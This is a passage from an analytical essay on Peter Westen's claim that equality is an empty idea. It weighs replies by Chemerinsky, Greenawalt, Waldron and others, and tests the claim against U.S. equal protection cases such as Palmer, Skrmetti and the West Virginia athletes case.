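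The picketing case, *Carey v. Brown*, belongs to the first group, as do cases about voting. People can have a right to vote without having a right to an equal vote. Westen points out that the Constitution gives every state two senators whatever its population, so a vote for the Senate counts for more in a small state. In some special-purpose districts, the law allots votes by how much land people own. Shareholders with the same number of shares have the same number of votes, but only because the company's rule attaches one vote to each share.

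Westen's example of a suspect classification is *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950), in which Texas refused to admit Heman Sweatt to an all-white law school because he was black. Westen points out that race is sometimes relevant to how a state should treat people. A public health service may consider it when screening for sickle-cell anaemia, and a public broadcaster may do so when casting *Othello*. So a court cannot call Sweatt the equal of the white applicants simply by saying that race is irrelevant. It first has to explain why Texas could not consider his race, by identifying the harm that exclusion did to him and showing that the Constitution protects people against that harm. On one view, the harm was that exclusion marked him as racially inferior.

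Judges and scholars had not agreed on what the harm was. The proposals Westen collects include stigma, treatment as a moral inferior, and the loss of an opportunity because of an inborn trait unrelated to ability. Others are based on a right to be a respected and participating member of society, or to equal concern and respect. These proposals would lead to different results in some cases. Westen suspects that courts may have failed to choose among them because the clause is worded in terms of equality, which allows judges to reach a conclusion without naming the injury.

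The third example, *Morey v. Doud* (1957), concerned a state law that regulated firms selling money orders but exempted American Express by name. A competitor complained that the law treated the two firms differently. Westen thinks whether it did depends on which rule should govern the trade. The state treated them alike if it should regulate every firm that lacks the size and assets of American Express, but differently if it should regulate every seller of money orders. The Court found for the competitor, but overruled the decision in 1976.

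Westen still sees value in courts asking for a rational basis, because asking makes a government give a reason for whatever it does to people, including when it does the same to everyone.

All three examples support the claim that equality is redundant. Cohen summed up the trouble with equal protection by borrowing Gertrude Stein's remark about Oakland, "there is no there there". But a redundant step can be harmless, so Westen needs cases where it led to a wrong answer.

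### Four mistakes that Westen attributes to the word

One of the four mistakes Westen describes is treating equality as an independent norm, like freedom of speech. He quotes a Supreme Court justice who wrote that the Equal Protection Clause confers no substantive rights, and a scholar who thought the clause could get its substance from the meaning of equality itself. In Westen's view, both overlook the rights that the clause must take from elsewhere. The remarks show that lawyers disagree about the clause, but Westen does not trace any particular wrong decision to either remark.

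Another mistake is to assume that people who are equal for one purpose are equal for every purpose. Marco DeFunis, a white applicant, sued the University of Washington after its law school rejected him while giving preference to minority applicants. Some argued that *Sweatt* had established that black and white applicants are equal, so a school could not exclude DeFunis because of his race any more than it could exclude Sweatt. Westen thinks this treats moral equality like the equation 1 + 1 = 2, which is true in every context. If Sweatt won because Texas had branded him as inferior, DeFunis was not like him, because no one had done that to DeFunis. If Sweatt won because a state needs a very good reason to classify people by race, the two cases could still differ, because Texas was trying to preserve segregation and Washington was trying to end it.

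However, people can reach the same conclusion without confusing morality with arithmetic. In a passage Westen cites, the constitutional scholar Alexander Bickel argued that exclusion by race as such must be what offends the Constitution, whatever the colour of the person excluded. This is a substantive principle about race, and his disagreement with Westen would be the same if neither of them used the word "equality".

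The third mistake comes from the levels of scrutiny. Suppose a state forbids shops that sell sexually explicit books to open within a mile of one another. A court that asks directly about the right to sell such books can give that right the weight it deserves, perhaps less than the right to sell political books. If the court asks about equality, it may reason that the state is classifying people by their exercise of a fundamental right, and that all such laws must pass the strictest test. Sexually explicit books then get the same protection as political books, although no one has decided that they should. Westen cites a federal appeals court that reasoned this way about adult cinemas in 1975 and was reversed by the Supreme Court the following year.

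Westen accepts that a court could avoid the error by adjusting its scrutiny to the right at stake, and that judges can give interests different weights within one level. He claims only that the system can lead to mistakes. The cinema case fits this claim, but it also shows that judges who kept the doctrine were able to correct the mistake.

The fourth mistake concerns remedies. In 1949 Justice Robert Jackson explained why he preferred to rely on equal protection when striking down a law. If a court holds that a law violates a right, no government can regulate the conduct. If it holds only that the law is unequal, the legislature can either repeal it or extend it to everybody. Westen replies that the choice of remedies depends on the right. If a city excludes the Libertarian Party from a public forum, and the party has only a right to neutral treatment, the city can admit the party or close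 the forum to all parties. A claim of equality may also allow only one remedy. Suppose parents must support their sons until 21 but their daughters only until 18, and a woman of 20 sues. Lowering the age for sons would not make up for the two years of support she has already missed, so she needs payment for those years.

Jackson was right, though, that some rights leave no choice of remedy. Westen himself notes that the only remedy for a law against practising Catholicism is to strike it down.

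Westen's best evidence is *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). After a court found that the city of Jackson, Mississippi, had unlawfully run a swimming pool for white people only, the city closed the pool to everyone. Black residents sued again, but the Supreme Court ruled against them, reasoning that the closure affected black and white residents alike. According to Westen, the residents were objecting to an insult as well as to the loss of a place to swim. The city had declared them unfit to share the water with white people when it excluded them, and it repeated that insult when it closed the pool.

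Westen admits that no one can prove the word "equality" misled the justices, since they may have believed that the Equal Protection Clause gives no protection against insult. He offers circumstantial evidence that they did not. The Court discussed stigma in the same case, but only under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), it had struck down a ban on interracial marriage even though the ban applied to both races. In 1976 it indirectly accepted that closing a pool to stigmatise black people would not be equal treatment.

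This evidence makes it plausible that the justices were confused, but less plausible that the language of equality confused them. The Court applied the same clause in *Loving* and rejected the same argument about identical treatment. Judges have to identify the injury correctly whether they reason about equality or rights. A judge in *Palmer* who thought only about rights could have asked whether anyone has a right to a municipal swimming pool, answered no, and dismissed the case.

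Westen also believes that the word equality gives one side of an argument an unfair advantage. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), Chief Justice Earl Warren presented one person, one vote as a demand for equality. Justice John Marshall Harlan, in dissent, had to argue that the Constitution does not guarantee complete equality in voting. Westen thinks Harlan should have claimed equality for his own side. Warren wanted each vote to have equal weight relative to all the votes in the state, and Harlan could have asked for equal weight relative to the votes in each legal district. In Westen's view, supporters of the proposed Equal Rights Amendment gained a similar advantage. The amendment's text forbids the denial of "equality of rights" on account of sex. It would mean the same if it forbade the denial of rights on account of sex, but its opponents would not then have had to argue against equality.

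### The minimum height for police officers

In his 1990 book, Westen gave more attention to the persuasive force of the word "equality". The word has this force in disputes over what lawyers call disparate impact, the uneven effect of a neutral rule. Waldron discusses one such dispute, over a police height rule in a city where only a tenth of recent recruits are women, partly because few women apply.

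Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to be officers, and 70 of the men and 10 of the women meet the height requirement. Westen thinks a complaint about this is really a complaint about an unjust rule. That view fits a critic who thinks height has little to do with being a good officer.

But this critic's complaint applies to the 30 short men as much as to the 90 short women, while a complaint about disparate impact is specifically about women. A second critic might object that the rule keeps nearly all women out of the police, and she could still object even if height were slightly useful in the job. She needs another standard, perhaps that a city should not largely close a public occupation to one sex for a small benefit. Westen's translation of her complaint into "the rule is unjust" is not wrong, but it does not distinguish her from the first critic.

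This example is better evidence of confusion than most of the constitutional cases. Three people can all demand equal treatment when one means the same threshold for everyone, another means the same chance for people of the same ability, and the third means a police force that is in practice open to both sexes. Waldron gives another example from the Iraqi missile attacks on Israel in 1991. Israel issued gas masks to its citizens but not to residents of the occupied territories, saying it had too few for everyone. It could say that it applied the test of citizenship impartially, while its critics could say that the residents faced the same danger. Waldron agrees with Westen that people should identify the principles in dispute behind such claims, and thinks doing so clarifies much of the modern debate about discrimination.

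### Whether the word is to blame

Chemerinsky answered in *In Defense of Equality* that none of the faults Westen describes is inherent in the concept. A court that treats DeFunis as Sweatt's equal for every purpose, or a city that regards a closed pool as a remedy, has forgotten to ask what people are supposed to be equal in, and can correct the mistake by asking. He added that Westen does not really do away with equality but only hides it under another label.

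Westen conceded in advance that a court could have decided *Palmer* correctly in the language of equality, and that equality does not force anyone into error. But he argued that it invites error by distracting people from the underlying right, and he asked why anyone should take that risk. The answer depends on whether the word has any benefits.

Chemerinsky thinks the word "equality" is useful for showing that different treatment matters at all. Waldron suggests another use. He regards "equality", like "liberty" and "fraternity", as a slogan that alerts political theorists to a particular tradition of arguments. It can do this without a precise meaning because the people using it know the texts and doctrines involved. Ross similarly defended the word "right" as useful for presenting the law, even though he thought it referred to nothing.

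Westen attributes the persuasive power of the word *equality* largely to its ambiguities and favourable associations. Waldron also objects that Westen never considers whether appeals to equality persuade people because the reasons behind them are good. Warren's opinion in *Reynolds* may have prevailed because one person, one vote is a better principle than Harlan's, whatever either of them called it. The language of rights is persuasive too. In the American dispute over abortion, one side speaks of a right to life and the other of a right to choose, and each tries to make its opponents argue against a right.

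The third premise of Westen's syllogism is therefore true in a weak sense, because the word equality does sometimes confuse people. Westen does not show that it confuses them more than the word rights would, so there is little reason to keep one and drop the other. The objections do not rule out a more moderate recommendation, that anyone who appeals to equality should state the standard they are applying.

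### Which patients are alike?

The charge can be tested on a recent dispute, the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025). Tennessee prohibits doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria, the distress that some people feel because their gender identity differs from their sex at birth. Doctors may give minors the same drugs for some other conditions, such as puberty that begins too early. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), 26 other states had similar laws. The Court upheld Tennessee's law by six votes to three.

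Both sides accepted that a state must treat similarly situated people alike, but they disagreed about which people are similarly situated. Tennessee allows a doctor to prescribe testosterone to a fourteen-year-old boy whose puberty is late, but not to a fourteen-year-old transgender boy, whose sex at birth was female.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the law classifies patients by their age and by the condition a doctor is treating. The two teenagers have different conditions, so they are not similarly situated. The law denies the drugs to patients with gender dysphoria whatever their sex. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, noted that the majority also concluded that Tennessee had not targeted transgender people as a class. The majority therefore left open whether a law that did so would need a stronger justification.

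Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the law classifies patients by sex. Both teenagers want a drug to give them a typically male body, and a doctor has to know their sex at birth to tell which of them may have it. On this view they are alike in the relevant respect, and Tennessee's law had to pass intermediate scrutiny, the test courts apply to sex distinctions.

The formal principle is clearly empty here, because each side can apply it correctly to its own classification. But the case gives little support to Westen's charge that the word "equality" causes confusion. The justices argued openly about which feature of the patients counted and why. If they had dropped the word "equal" and asked whether minors have a right not to be subject to sex-based rules without a strong reason, they would still have had to decide whether this rule was sex-based.

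The case may still involve something like Westen's third mistake. How the Court classified the law determined the level of scrutiny, which largely determined how closely the Court would examine the medical evidence. Roberts acknowledged a fierce debate about whether the treatments are safe and effective, but wrote that the clause "does not resolve these disagreements" because legislators, not judges, should settle them. Sotomayor accused the majority of retreating from meaningful review. Justice Elena Kagan agreed with her that the stricter test should apply, because it exposes laws that rest on stereotypes or prejudice. But Kagan took no view on whether Tennessee would pass it, since the evidence was extensive, complex and disputed. The justices therefore had to argue about categories before harm and benefit, and for the majority the first argument mostly replaced the second.

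### Which athletes are alike?

The phrase "similarly situated" was important again a year later in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), where a Supreme Court majority upheld West Virginia and Idaho laws that reserve girls' and women's sports teams for biological females. B. P. J., a transgender girl, wanted to join her school's cross-country and track teams. She accepted that a state may exclude most biological males, but argued for an exception for those who identify as female and have taken puberty blockers or hormones.

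This time the Court agreed that the laws classified people by sex, and it applied the intermediate test. It found that the laws served safety and fair competition and reflected that the sexes are "not similarly situated in certain circumstances". States did not have to compare athletes one by one. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called such assessments "an almost impossible task" for judges to perform equitably, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds West Virginia, Idaho bans on transgender athletes* (2026).

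Sotomayor agreed that B. P. J. had no claim under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, but dissented on equal protection. She wanted a lower court to determine whether transgender girls who have not gone through male puberty have a physical advantage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported her objection that states could now exclude these girls based only on a belief that they have an advantage, even if the facts show they have none.

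The two sides were closer on the standard here than in *Skrmetti*. Both could accept that safety and fair competition are the purposes that make a difference between athletes relevant, but they disagreed about how finely a state must sort people to serve those purposes. The majority allowed the state to rely on a general difference between the sexes, while Sotomayor thought it was an unresolved question of fact whether that generalisation was accurate for athletes like B. P. J. Waldron's point about the grocer's scale applies, since athletes who differ on a coarse measure may be alike on a finer one. How fine the measure should be depends on how one weighs the unfairness to a girl whom the general rule wrongly excludes against the burden of examining athletes individually, and neither the formal principle nor the facts alone can determine the answer.

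The Court did not decide whether schools may choose to let transgender girls compete on girls' teams. Kavanaugh noted in a footnote that lower courts were considering the question. The second half of the formal principle requires people to treat unlike cases differently. If the majority had meant the principle literally, its finding that the sexes are not similarly situated in sport would have obliged every school to separate them. The Court used the finding only to permit a distinction. Westen could explain this by saying that "not similarly situated" here means that no constitutional rule requires the same treatment, which leaves open whether some other rule forbids it.

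## The reply that unequal treatment needs a justification

Burton attacked Westen's view of rules but largely left his view of equality alone. The 1983 replies defended the formal principle of equality. Chemerinsky argued that it adds a point missing from any list of rights, that a difference in treatment matters and needs a reason. D'Amato and Greenawalt each offered a hypothetical case that they thought Westen's account could not handle.

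### Insufficient or empty?

Chemerinsky's *In Defense of Equality* grants that nobody can apply the formal principle without a standard. He thinks this proves only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself, which doesn't make it unnecessary. He therefore has to show that the principle still adds something after people have found their standard.

The principle that likes should be treated alike adds nothing to a complete standard, such as $20 an hour for A, B and C in the earlier example. But people's views are often less complete. Suppose the employer has decided only that hours are relevant to pay and that nothing else is. She hasn't chosen a rate, so she can't work out what to pay anyone. If she adds the principle, A and B, who both work 40 hours, must earn the same. She may pay them $500 each or $800 each, but the principle looks necessary to rule out paying one $500 and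 the other $800.

Westen can answer that the employer's view already implied this result. If she holds that only hours are relevant to pay, she holds that pay is a function of hours, pay = f(h), though she has yet to choose f. A function gives one output for each input, so if A and B have the same h, they have the same pay, and an employer who accepts the formula but pays them differently contradicts herself. This is true of every function of hours, however unfair, including one that pays C more for 30 hours than A for 40.

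This answer is correct, but it weakens Westen's claim that equality adds nothing to rights. The employer's view requires certain employees' wages to match without entitling any of them to a particular amount, and most people would call that a view about equality. Chemerinsky's charge that Westen keeps the idea of equality and hides it under a different label has some force here, because Westen can call the view a right only by using his broad definition of rights.

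### Why a difference should matter

Chemerinsky also claims, more ambitiously, that we need the concept of equality to see that different treatment matters. Suppose a town has spare firewood and delivers a load to each house on the odd-numbered side of a street. No household has a right to firewood, and nobody could have complained if the town had kept it all. A lawyer who checked each household's rights one at a time would find nothing wrong. Yet the people on the even-numbered side would ask why they got none, and most of us would think the town owes them an answer.

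In his reply in the *Michigan Law Review*, Westen illustrated his thesis with the Declaration of Independence's statement that "all men are created equal", and argued that the confusions come from neglecting what the word "equal" means. The example fits his thesis because slaveholders signed the Declaration, and the word did not oblige them to say who shared in which rights. He would presumably also say that the even-numbered households in the firewood example cannot show that they are their neighbours' equals until they name a respect that matters, such as paying the same local taxes. Westen dealt separately with Chemerinsky's view that the word is rhetorically useful, which could be true even if the word had no content.

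Equal treatment can also need a justification, which is a problem for the idea that only unequal treatment does. Waldron repeats an example that Westen took from the philosopher William Frankena, in which a ruler boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself. The ruler treated everyone the same, but he still owed his subjects a justification, which he could not have given. Westen valued the rational-basis test because it requires governments to give reasons even when they treat everyone the same. If the duty were only to give reasons for any treatment, equal or not, it would have nothing to do with equality.

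The firewood case is different, because the town needs a reason only when it gives to some households and not to others. Chemerinsky's claim is right to this extent, but it does not hold for everybody who gives things away. Gillespie's passer-by, who gives a coin to one of two equally needy beggars, arguably owes the other no explanation, and the same goes for a neighbour who leaves some logs at one door and not the next. The town differs because it holds the firewood on behalf of all its residents. The norm that public bodies must not favour some residents without a reason is substantive, and it comes from a view about what governments are for. The formal principle applies in the same way to the town and the neighbour, so it cannot explain why only the town has to give a reason.

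### What a counterexample would have to do

In *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?*, D'Amato agreed with much of Westen's article. He credited Westen with clearing away much of the rhetoric of equal protection, which he said properly belongs to substantive due process. This doctrine lets American courts protect basic liberties against a law even if the government follows fair procedures. But D'Amato objected to the absolute form of Westen's thesis, and thought that a single hypothetical case from his constitutional law teaching contradicted it. If equality has content in one case, it will have content in others, and Westen's position is then not the "logically tight construct" Westen claimed.

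D'Amato is right that one exception refutes a universal claim, but it is hard to see what could count as one. Each person's treatment would have to be acceptable on its own, since otherwise the complaint would be an ordinary one about a right, yet the combination would have to be wrong. Anyone explaining why it is wrong would have to state a norm, perhaps that officials should decide similar cases uniformly, and Westen would classify that norm as a right, as he did with the imaginary terms of the Rhodes scholarships.

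This move makes Westen's thesis weaker than many of his readers took it to be. Under the thesis, there can still be wrongs that consist entirely in a difference between how two people are treated, but the norms against those wrongs don't count as principles of equality.

### Greenawalt's twins

In a more detailed reply in the *Columbia Law Review*, Greenawalt separated the formal principle from what he called substantive principles of equality, such as "siblings should be treated equally" and "racial differences should be considered irrelevant". He argued that Westen had defined the formal principle too narrowly, had overlooked the normative force it has even on that narrow definition, and had excluded the substantive principles simply by declining to count them as principles of equality.

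The complaint about normative force is the most interesting, and Greenawalt supported it with a burglary case that Hellman (2014) describes in *Equality Under the Law*. Identical twins with identical backgrounds have each committed a burglary and are equally to blame. It is unclear whether probation or prison is the right punishment. One judge gives the first twin probation. A different judge, who believes both twins should go to prison, must now sentence the second. Greenawalt argues that this judge still has a reason to choose probation, though he thinks it is the wrong sentence.

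On Westen's definitions, the principle does not support probation. The second judge believes the correct standard prescribes prison for both twins, so treating them alike means sending the second twin to prison, as the first judge should have done with the first. Greenawalt compares the twins' sentences with each other, while Westen compares each sentence with the standard. The two comparisons give different results only after an error or when the standard leaves a choice, which may be why the difference between them is easy to overlook.

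Some reasons for matching the first judge's sentence have little to do with equality. If the right punishment is unclear, the first judge's decision is evidence about it, and the second judge might defer to it a little. He might also worry that the family, or the public, would lose confidence in the courts if the sentences differed. A fair test of Greenawalt's claim has to exclude these reasons.

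Peters (2000), in *Outcomes, Reasons, and Equality*, adapts an example about dessert to test whether equal treatment is itself a reason to repeat a mistake. Emily and Andy are equally entitled to dessert after dinner. Emily finishes first and her parent gives her chocolate cake, then regrets it because of the fat and sugar. Andy now asks for his. The parent may give in to keep the peace or so that the children will think her fair. Peters calls these consequentialist reasons and accepts them. He then changes the story so that Emily eats early and leaves for a drama rehearsal, Andy comes home later from soccer, and neither can find out what the other had. Giving Andy cake would no longer prevent any resentment. Peters suspects that many people would still feel some reason, however small, to give it to him. He thinks they are wrong, because only consequences can justify repeating a mistake.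 Greenawalt had defended the feeling in 1997.

The principle in dispute is that one person's treatment is in itself a reason to treat an identically situated person the same way. Peters thinks this principle is false, and a tautology cannot be false. So whether or not he is right, "treat like cases alike" has content on this reading, which Hellman points out is familiar to lawyers because it restates the doctrine of following precedent. Westen can reply that he analysed a different reading, or that the second twin has a comparative right to the first twin's sentence, but neither reply shows that this reading is empty.

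Greenawalt's complaint about definitions remains. We can see what the substantive principles add by asking which outcomes each one rules out. Suppose Emily and Andy have both finished their dinner.

| Principle | Both get cake | Neither gets cake | Only Emily gets cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat likes alike (no standard supplied) | allowed | allowed | allowed, if some difference between them counts |
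| Siblings should be treated equally | allowed | allowed | ruled out |
| Every child who finishes dinner gets cake | allowed | ruled out | ruled out |
| Give a reason for any difference in treatment | allowed | allowed | allowed with a reason |

"Siblings should be treated equally" rules out something that the formal principle allows, and a parent could reasonably reject it. Westen would call it a right, as he does the rule that votes should weigh the same, but almost everyone else would call it a principle of equality. It still needs a further standard, because "equally" leaves open whether a four-year-old and a fifteen-year-old should get portions of the same size.

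### The presumption of equality

Chemerinsky's idea that differences in treatment need reasons is a version of a more general principle. Philosophers call it the presumption of equality, and it says to treat people the same unless there is a reason not to. It seems modest because it permits any difference that someone can justify. Many people also assume that "treat like cases alike" means the same thing in practice.

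Westen denied this in his 1990 book, and Waldron, who disagreed with him about much else, thought he was right. The formal principle forbids treating unlikes alike as much as it forbids treating likes differently, so it gives no reason to favour sameness. Hellman's example of the driving age shows how common it is to treat unlikes alike. If the purpose of a minimum age of sixteen is to keep immature drivers off the road, a reckless seventeen-year-old and a careful one are relevantly different, but both may get a licence. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer, whom she quotes, holds that treating unlike cases alike in this way is at the heart of equality. That may be a good ideal, but it contradicts the formal principle's requirement to treat unlikes differently.

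The presumption applies only when people are unsure who is relevantly like whom, because if they knew, the standard would settle the matter. It is therefore a rule for acting under doubt. Let p be the probability that two people are relevantly alike. Let D be the harm of treating them differently if they are alike, and S the harm of treating them the same if they are not. The expected harm of different treatment is pD and that of the same treatment is (1 − p)S, so it is better to treat them the same when p is greater than S/(S + D). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If wrongly treating people differently is nine times worse than wrongly treating them the same, the threshold falls to one tenth, and an official should sometimes treat people the same even when they are probably different. Someone who believes in a general presumption of equality must think that D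 is usually much larger than S, but the formal principle assigns no value to either.

Waldron's example of the playroom shows how this belief can fail. He imagines finding the room wrecked. Each of his four children denies it and blames the others. The evidence clearly shows that three are guilty, and they go to bed without any tea. The evidence about the fourth is mixed. Under the presumption of equality, the fourth child should be punished like the rest. Waldron finds that neither automatic nor obvious. A parent might punish him for the sake of solidarity among the children. But if the punishment were grave, the presumption of innocence would apply, and it would require treating him differently because his guilt is uncertain, the same uncertainty that was supposed to call for equal treatment.

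The same arithmetic applies if the costs are reversed. If punishing an innocent child is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one off, the parent should punish the fourth child only if the probability of his guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent, and so should not punish him at even odds.

Another awkward result of the presumption of equality is that the fourth child's treatment depends on what the others did, even if that has no bearing on whether he joined in. If the evidence had cleared the other three and left him in doubt, the parent would have had to let him off. His treatment also depends on whom the parent compares him with. Sending him to bed would treat him the same as his brothers and sisters, and letting him stay up would treat him the same as every other child against whom there is no clear evidence.

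Hellman discusses a larger-scale example of this difficulty from American income tax. Suppose a person pays 10 per cent on the first $50,000 of income and 30 per cent on anything above it. Two unmarried partners who earn $50,000 each pay $10,000 in total. If the law taxes spouses on their joint income by the same schedule, every married couple with $100,000 pays $20,000, so marrying would cost these two $10,000. If the law taxes spouses separately, marriage costs them nothing, but a couple in which one spouse earns the whole $100,000 pays twice as much as a couple who earn $50,000 each. Each rule removes one difference in treatment and creates another, so a demand to justify differences applies to both and favours neither. A flat rate of 20 per cent would remove both differences, but only by giving up progressive taxation, which is itself a means of reducing inequality.

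People who agree about what to compare may still disagree about how far a distribution departs from equality. Waldron reports that the median household income in the United States in 1950, in constant 1967 dollars, was $2,592 for black households and $4,778 for white ones. In 1975 the figures were $5,452 and $8,860. The gap grew from $2,186 to $3,408, while the black median rose from 54 to about 62 per cent of the white one. Someone who thinks larger inequalities need stronger justifications has to decide whether this inequality became larger. Waldron thinks the answer depends on why one cares about inequality, since a wider gap may threaten social solidarity while a higher ratio may reduce the imbalance of economic power.

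### Equal shares as a starting point

Theories of distributive justice often presume that an equal division of goods is just and ask for a justification only when someone departs from it. John Rawls, for example, held that inequalities of wealth are just only if they make everyone better off than an equal division would. Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that result from people's choices but not those that result from luck. Stark (2018), in *The Presumption of Equality*, looked in such theories for an independent argument for the presumption and concluded that the existing arguments are unsound.

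One argument Stark examines, from the philosopher Samuel Freeman, relies on the formal principle. If everyone's natural talents are equally a matter of luck, then people are alike in that respect, and treating like cases alike means dividing equally what their talents produce. Stark objects that this does not lead to equal shares overall. Suppose Ann has 50 units from talent and 10 from her own choices, while Ben has 10 from talent and 30 from his choices. Pooling the 60 units from talent and splitting them evenly leaves Ann with 40 in total and Ben with 60. A luck egalitarian already considers this division just. An equal split of 50 each plays no part in the reasoning, even as a default. Westen could add that the formal principle contributes little here either, since the argument depends on the premise that luck is the respect that matters.

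Stark thinks that Rawls defended the presumption, but only through his social contract theory, in which just principles are those that people would agree to in a fair initial position. His defence will not persuade anyone who rejects that theory. She also considers and rejects treating the presumption as a view about who bears the burden of proof.

### Who owes a reason

The claim that unequal treatment needs a justification has some content, because a person can fail to give one, as the town does when it cannot explain its deliveries of firewood. But the requirement is weak without a test of what counts as a good reason. Waldron describes the only redheaded guest at a party, who announces that he should have a double helping of cake because redheads should always get more. He has given a reason, and he has even treated likes alike, since there are no other redheads at the party. We suspect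 that he chose this criterion to get more cake. To show that his reason is bad, the other guests need a view about what should determine the size of a helping, and they cannot get that view from a duty to give reasons.

Giving reasons does make it easier to hold people to their standards. Hellman defends "treat like cases alike" as a directive to the judge to treat in the same way the cases she herself finds alike, given the purpose of the statute. Suppose a judge is lenient to one burglar because of his clean record, and the following week she ignores the clean record of another. If she explained her first sentence, the second burglar's lawyer can quote that explanation back to her. If she explained neither, nobody can tell whether she has been inconsistent. Westen would rightly describe her mistake as a failure to apply her own rule, but without the duty to explain there would be no stated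 rule to apply.

Only some people have this duty. Judges and public authorities have it, and parents probably have it towards their children, which is why Andy's question about the cake deserves a reply. The passer-by with one coin does not have it. In each case, the duty depends on a relationship that exists before any comparison, such as the one between a government and the people it governs.

American constitutional law does not impose the duty uniformly either. The state has the burden of justifying a law that classifies people by race or sex, but a seller of money orders has to show that the law he challenges has no rational basis. If neither side can settle the facts, the side with the burden loses. In the West Virginia case, Sotomayor thought the athletes' physical advantage was an open question, so for her the result should have depended on whether the state could prove it. If courts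 presumed equality everywhere, the state would have to justify the money-order law in the same way. Courts demand more justification for laws that classify by race or sex largely because of how governments have used those distinctions in the past.

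## The reply that equal human worth is a principle with content

The critics of 1983 mostly defended the formal principle, and each time the content came from some other norm, such as a view about what officials owe the public. In his 1991 review, Waldron instead accepts most of what Westen wrote about phrases such as "equal treatment" and "equal protection" when people use them to praise or attack a rule. But he objects that Westen says almost nothing about how people should choose between rules. When people make that choice, he thinks, they often rely on a deeper principle that he, like the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, calls equal concern. It holds that everyone's interests must count, and count equally, in justifying a rule.

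### What Waldron concedes

The rule that weights votes by people's rationality can lead to equal votes without mentioning equality. Waldron adds that this is so even though the rule is comparative. If one voter were twice as rational as another, her vote would get twice the weight. Aristotle would call this an equality between two ratios, but "proportional" describes it just as well, and the moral question is still what should be proportional to what.

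He makes a similar concession about a country where every citizen has a right to assemble peacefully, but the police break up black people's demonstrations and leave white people's alone. The black demonstrators may complain of unequal treatment, but a ban on all demonstrations would not satisfy them. They want to exercise a right they have as citizens, whether or not anyone else is demonstrating.

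In the dispute over the minimum height for police officers, Westen would have people argue about whether the police need to be tall. Waldron replies that need is a matter of degree, so the city has to weigh the usefulness of tall officers against other goals, such as a force with more women in it. If someone then defends the height rule by saying that it confirms men's good opinion of themselves, a critic can answer that this reason serves only men, and that a public rule needs a reason that takes everyone's interests into account. Her answer appeals to equality, but it concerns which reasons can justify a rule for the whole city, and she can give it without proposing a height rule of her own.

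### Three ways to distribute gas masks

Waldron admits that the height example is a little contrived, and makes his main case with the gas masks that Israel issued only to its citizens. Giving everyone the same number of masks is no solution, because with fewer masks than people the only possible number is zero. He compares three rules for a shortage:

- **Citizens first:** citizens have priority over non-citizens. The government followed this rule.
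- **Rescuers first:** priority goes to people whose job is to help the victims of an attack.
- **Most vulnerable first:** priority goes to the people whom an attack would otherwise endanger most.

Giving masks to rescuers first leaves many people without them, but defenders of the policy can offer each of those people a reason. Waldron argues that because anyone may need a paramedic, a person without a mask is more likely to survive if the rescuers have masks than under any other distribution.

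Defenders of a citizens-first policy can't offer non-citizens a reason of this kind. Under that policy, non-citizens' interests make no difference to what an official decides, even if he claims to have considered them because he went through a list of all the inhabitants and decided whether to help each one.

Waldron denies that giving masks to the most vulnerable first discriminates in the same way as giving them to citizens first, because it aims to give everyone the same protection. He supposes that people who can shut themselves in a sealed room have a ten per cent chance of being harmed in an attack, while people with dilapidated homes, or none, have a fifty per cent chance. Masks would reduce the second group's risk to about ten per cent, so distributing them unequally makes people's protection more equal.

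To compare the rules, suppose a district has 1,000 inhabitants and 100 masks. Sealed rooms are available to 900 inhabitants but not to the other 100, who are all non-citizens. Of the 900 with sealed rooms, 100 are rescue workers. With masks, the rescue workers can treat the injured during an attack, which cuts everyone else's risk by two fifths but does not change their own. Under the citizens-first rule, the masks go to 100 citizens who have sealed rooms and are not rescue workers.

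| Who gets the masks | Risk without a sealed room | Risk with a sealed room | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 50% | 10% | 140 |
| Citizens | 50% | 10%, less for those with masks | at least 130 |
| Rescue workers | 30% | 6%, or 10% for rescue workers | 88 |
| The most vulnerable | 10% | 10% | 100 |

A mask reduces risk by forty points for a non-citizen without a sealed room, but by at most ten points for a citizen who has one. Anyone who cares about the safety of both and still gives the mask to the citizen must count the citizen's safety as at least four times as important, which is incompatible with equal concern.

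The principle of equal human worth does not settle the choice between the other two rules. The rescuers-first rule harms twelve fewer people, so a utilitarian, who gives everyone's welfare the same weight and wants the largest total, would prefer it. The most-vulnerable-first rule leaves nobody with a risk above ten per cent, so it would appeal to someone who wants equal protection, or who follows the maximin rule of making the worst-off position as good as possible. Some of this disagreement is factual. If the rescue workers could cut other people's risk by only a fifth, rescuers first would harm 114 people, and most vulnerable first would both harm fewer people and leave the worst-off in a better position. But with the original figures, people who agree on every fact can still disagree about what equal concern means.

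### Contested but not empty

Waldron agrees with Dworkin that equal concern is heavily contested, and adds that this doesn't make it empty. People contest a principle when they all accept it and disagree about what it requires. An official who puts citizens first can say that he treats like cases alike, because that principle is empty and fits any norm, but he can't as easily show that he gives everyone's interests equal weight. Freedom of speech is contested too, but few people who believe in it think that it allows the police to arrest someone for a lecture criticising the Governor.

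Later writers still disagree about equal concern. Knight argues that one aspect of Dworkin's principle supports utility, although Dworkin did not regard utility as a genuine value. Lever (2023), in *Equality and Constitutionality*, writes that the question of what it means to treat people as equals has dominated much constitutional practice and philosophy for fifty years. She thinks equality has several dimensions that cannot be reduced to one another, so legitimate claims of equality would conflict even in the best possible world.

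The gas mask argument also needs a premise about whose interests count. Waldron includes everyone the state governs, and so the residents of the occupied territories. Dworkin's own wording is narrower. In a passage from *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), quoted in O'Brian's *Equality in Law and Philosophy* (2010), he requires a government to show equal concern for "all those citizens over whom it claims dominion". Read literally, this gives non-citizens no claim to equal concern, so a policy of citizens first would not violate it. Westen could compare this with Sparta's equality among aristocrats.

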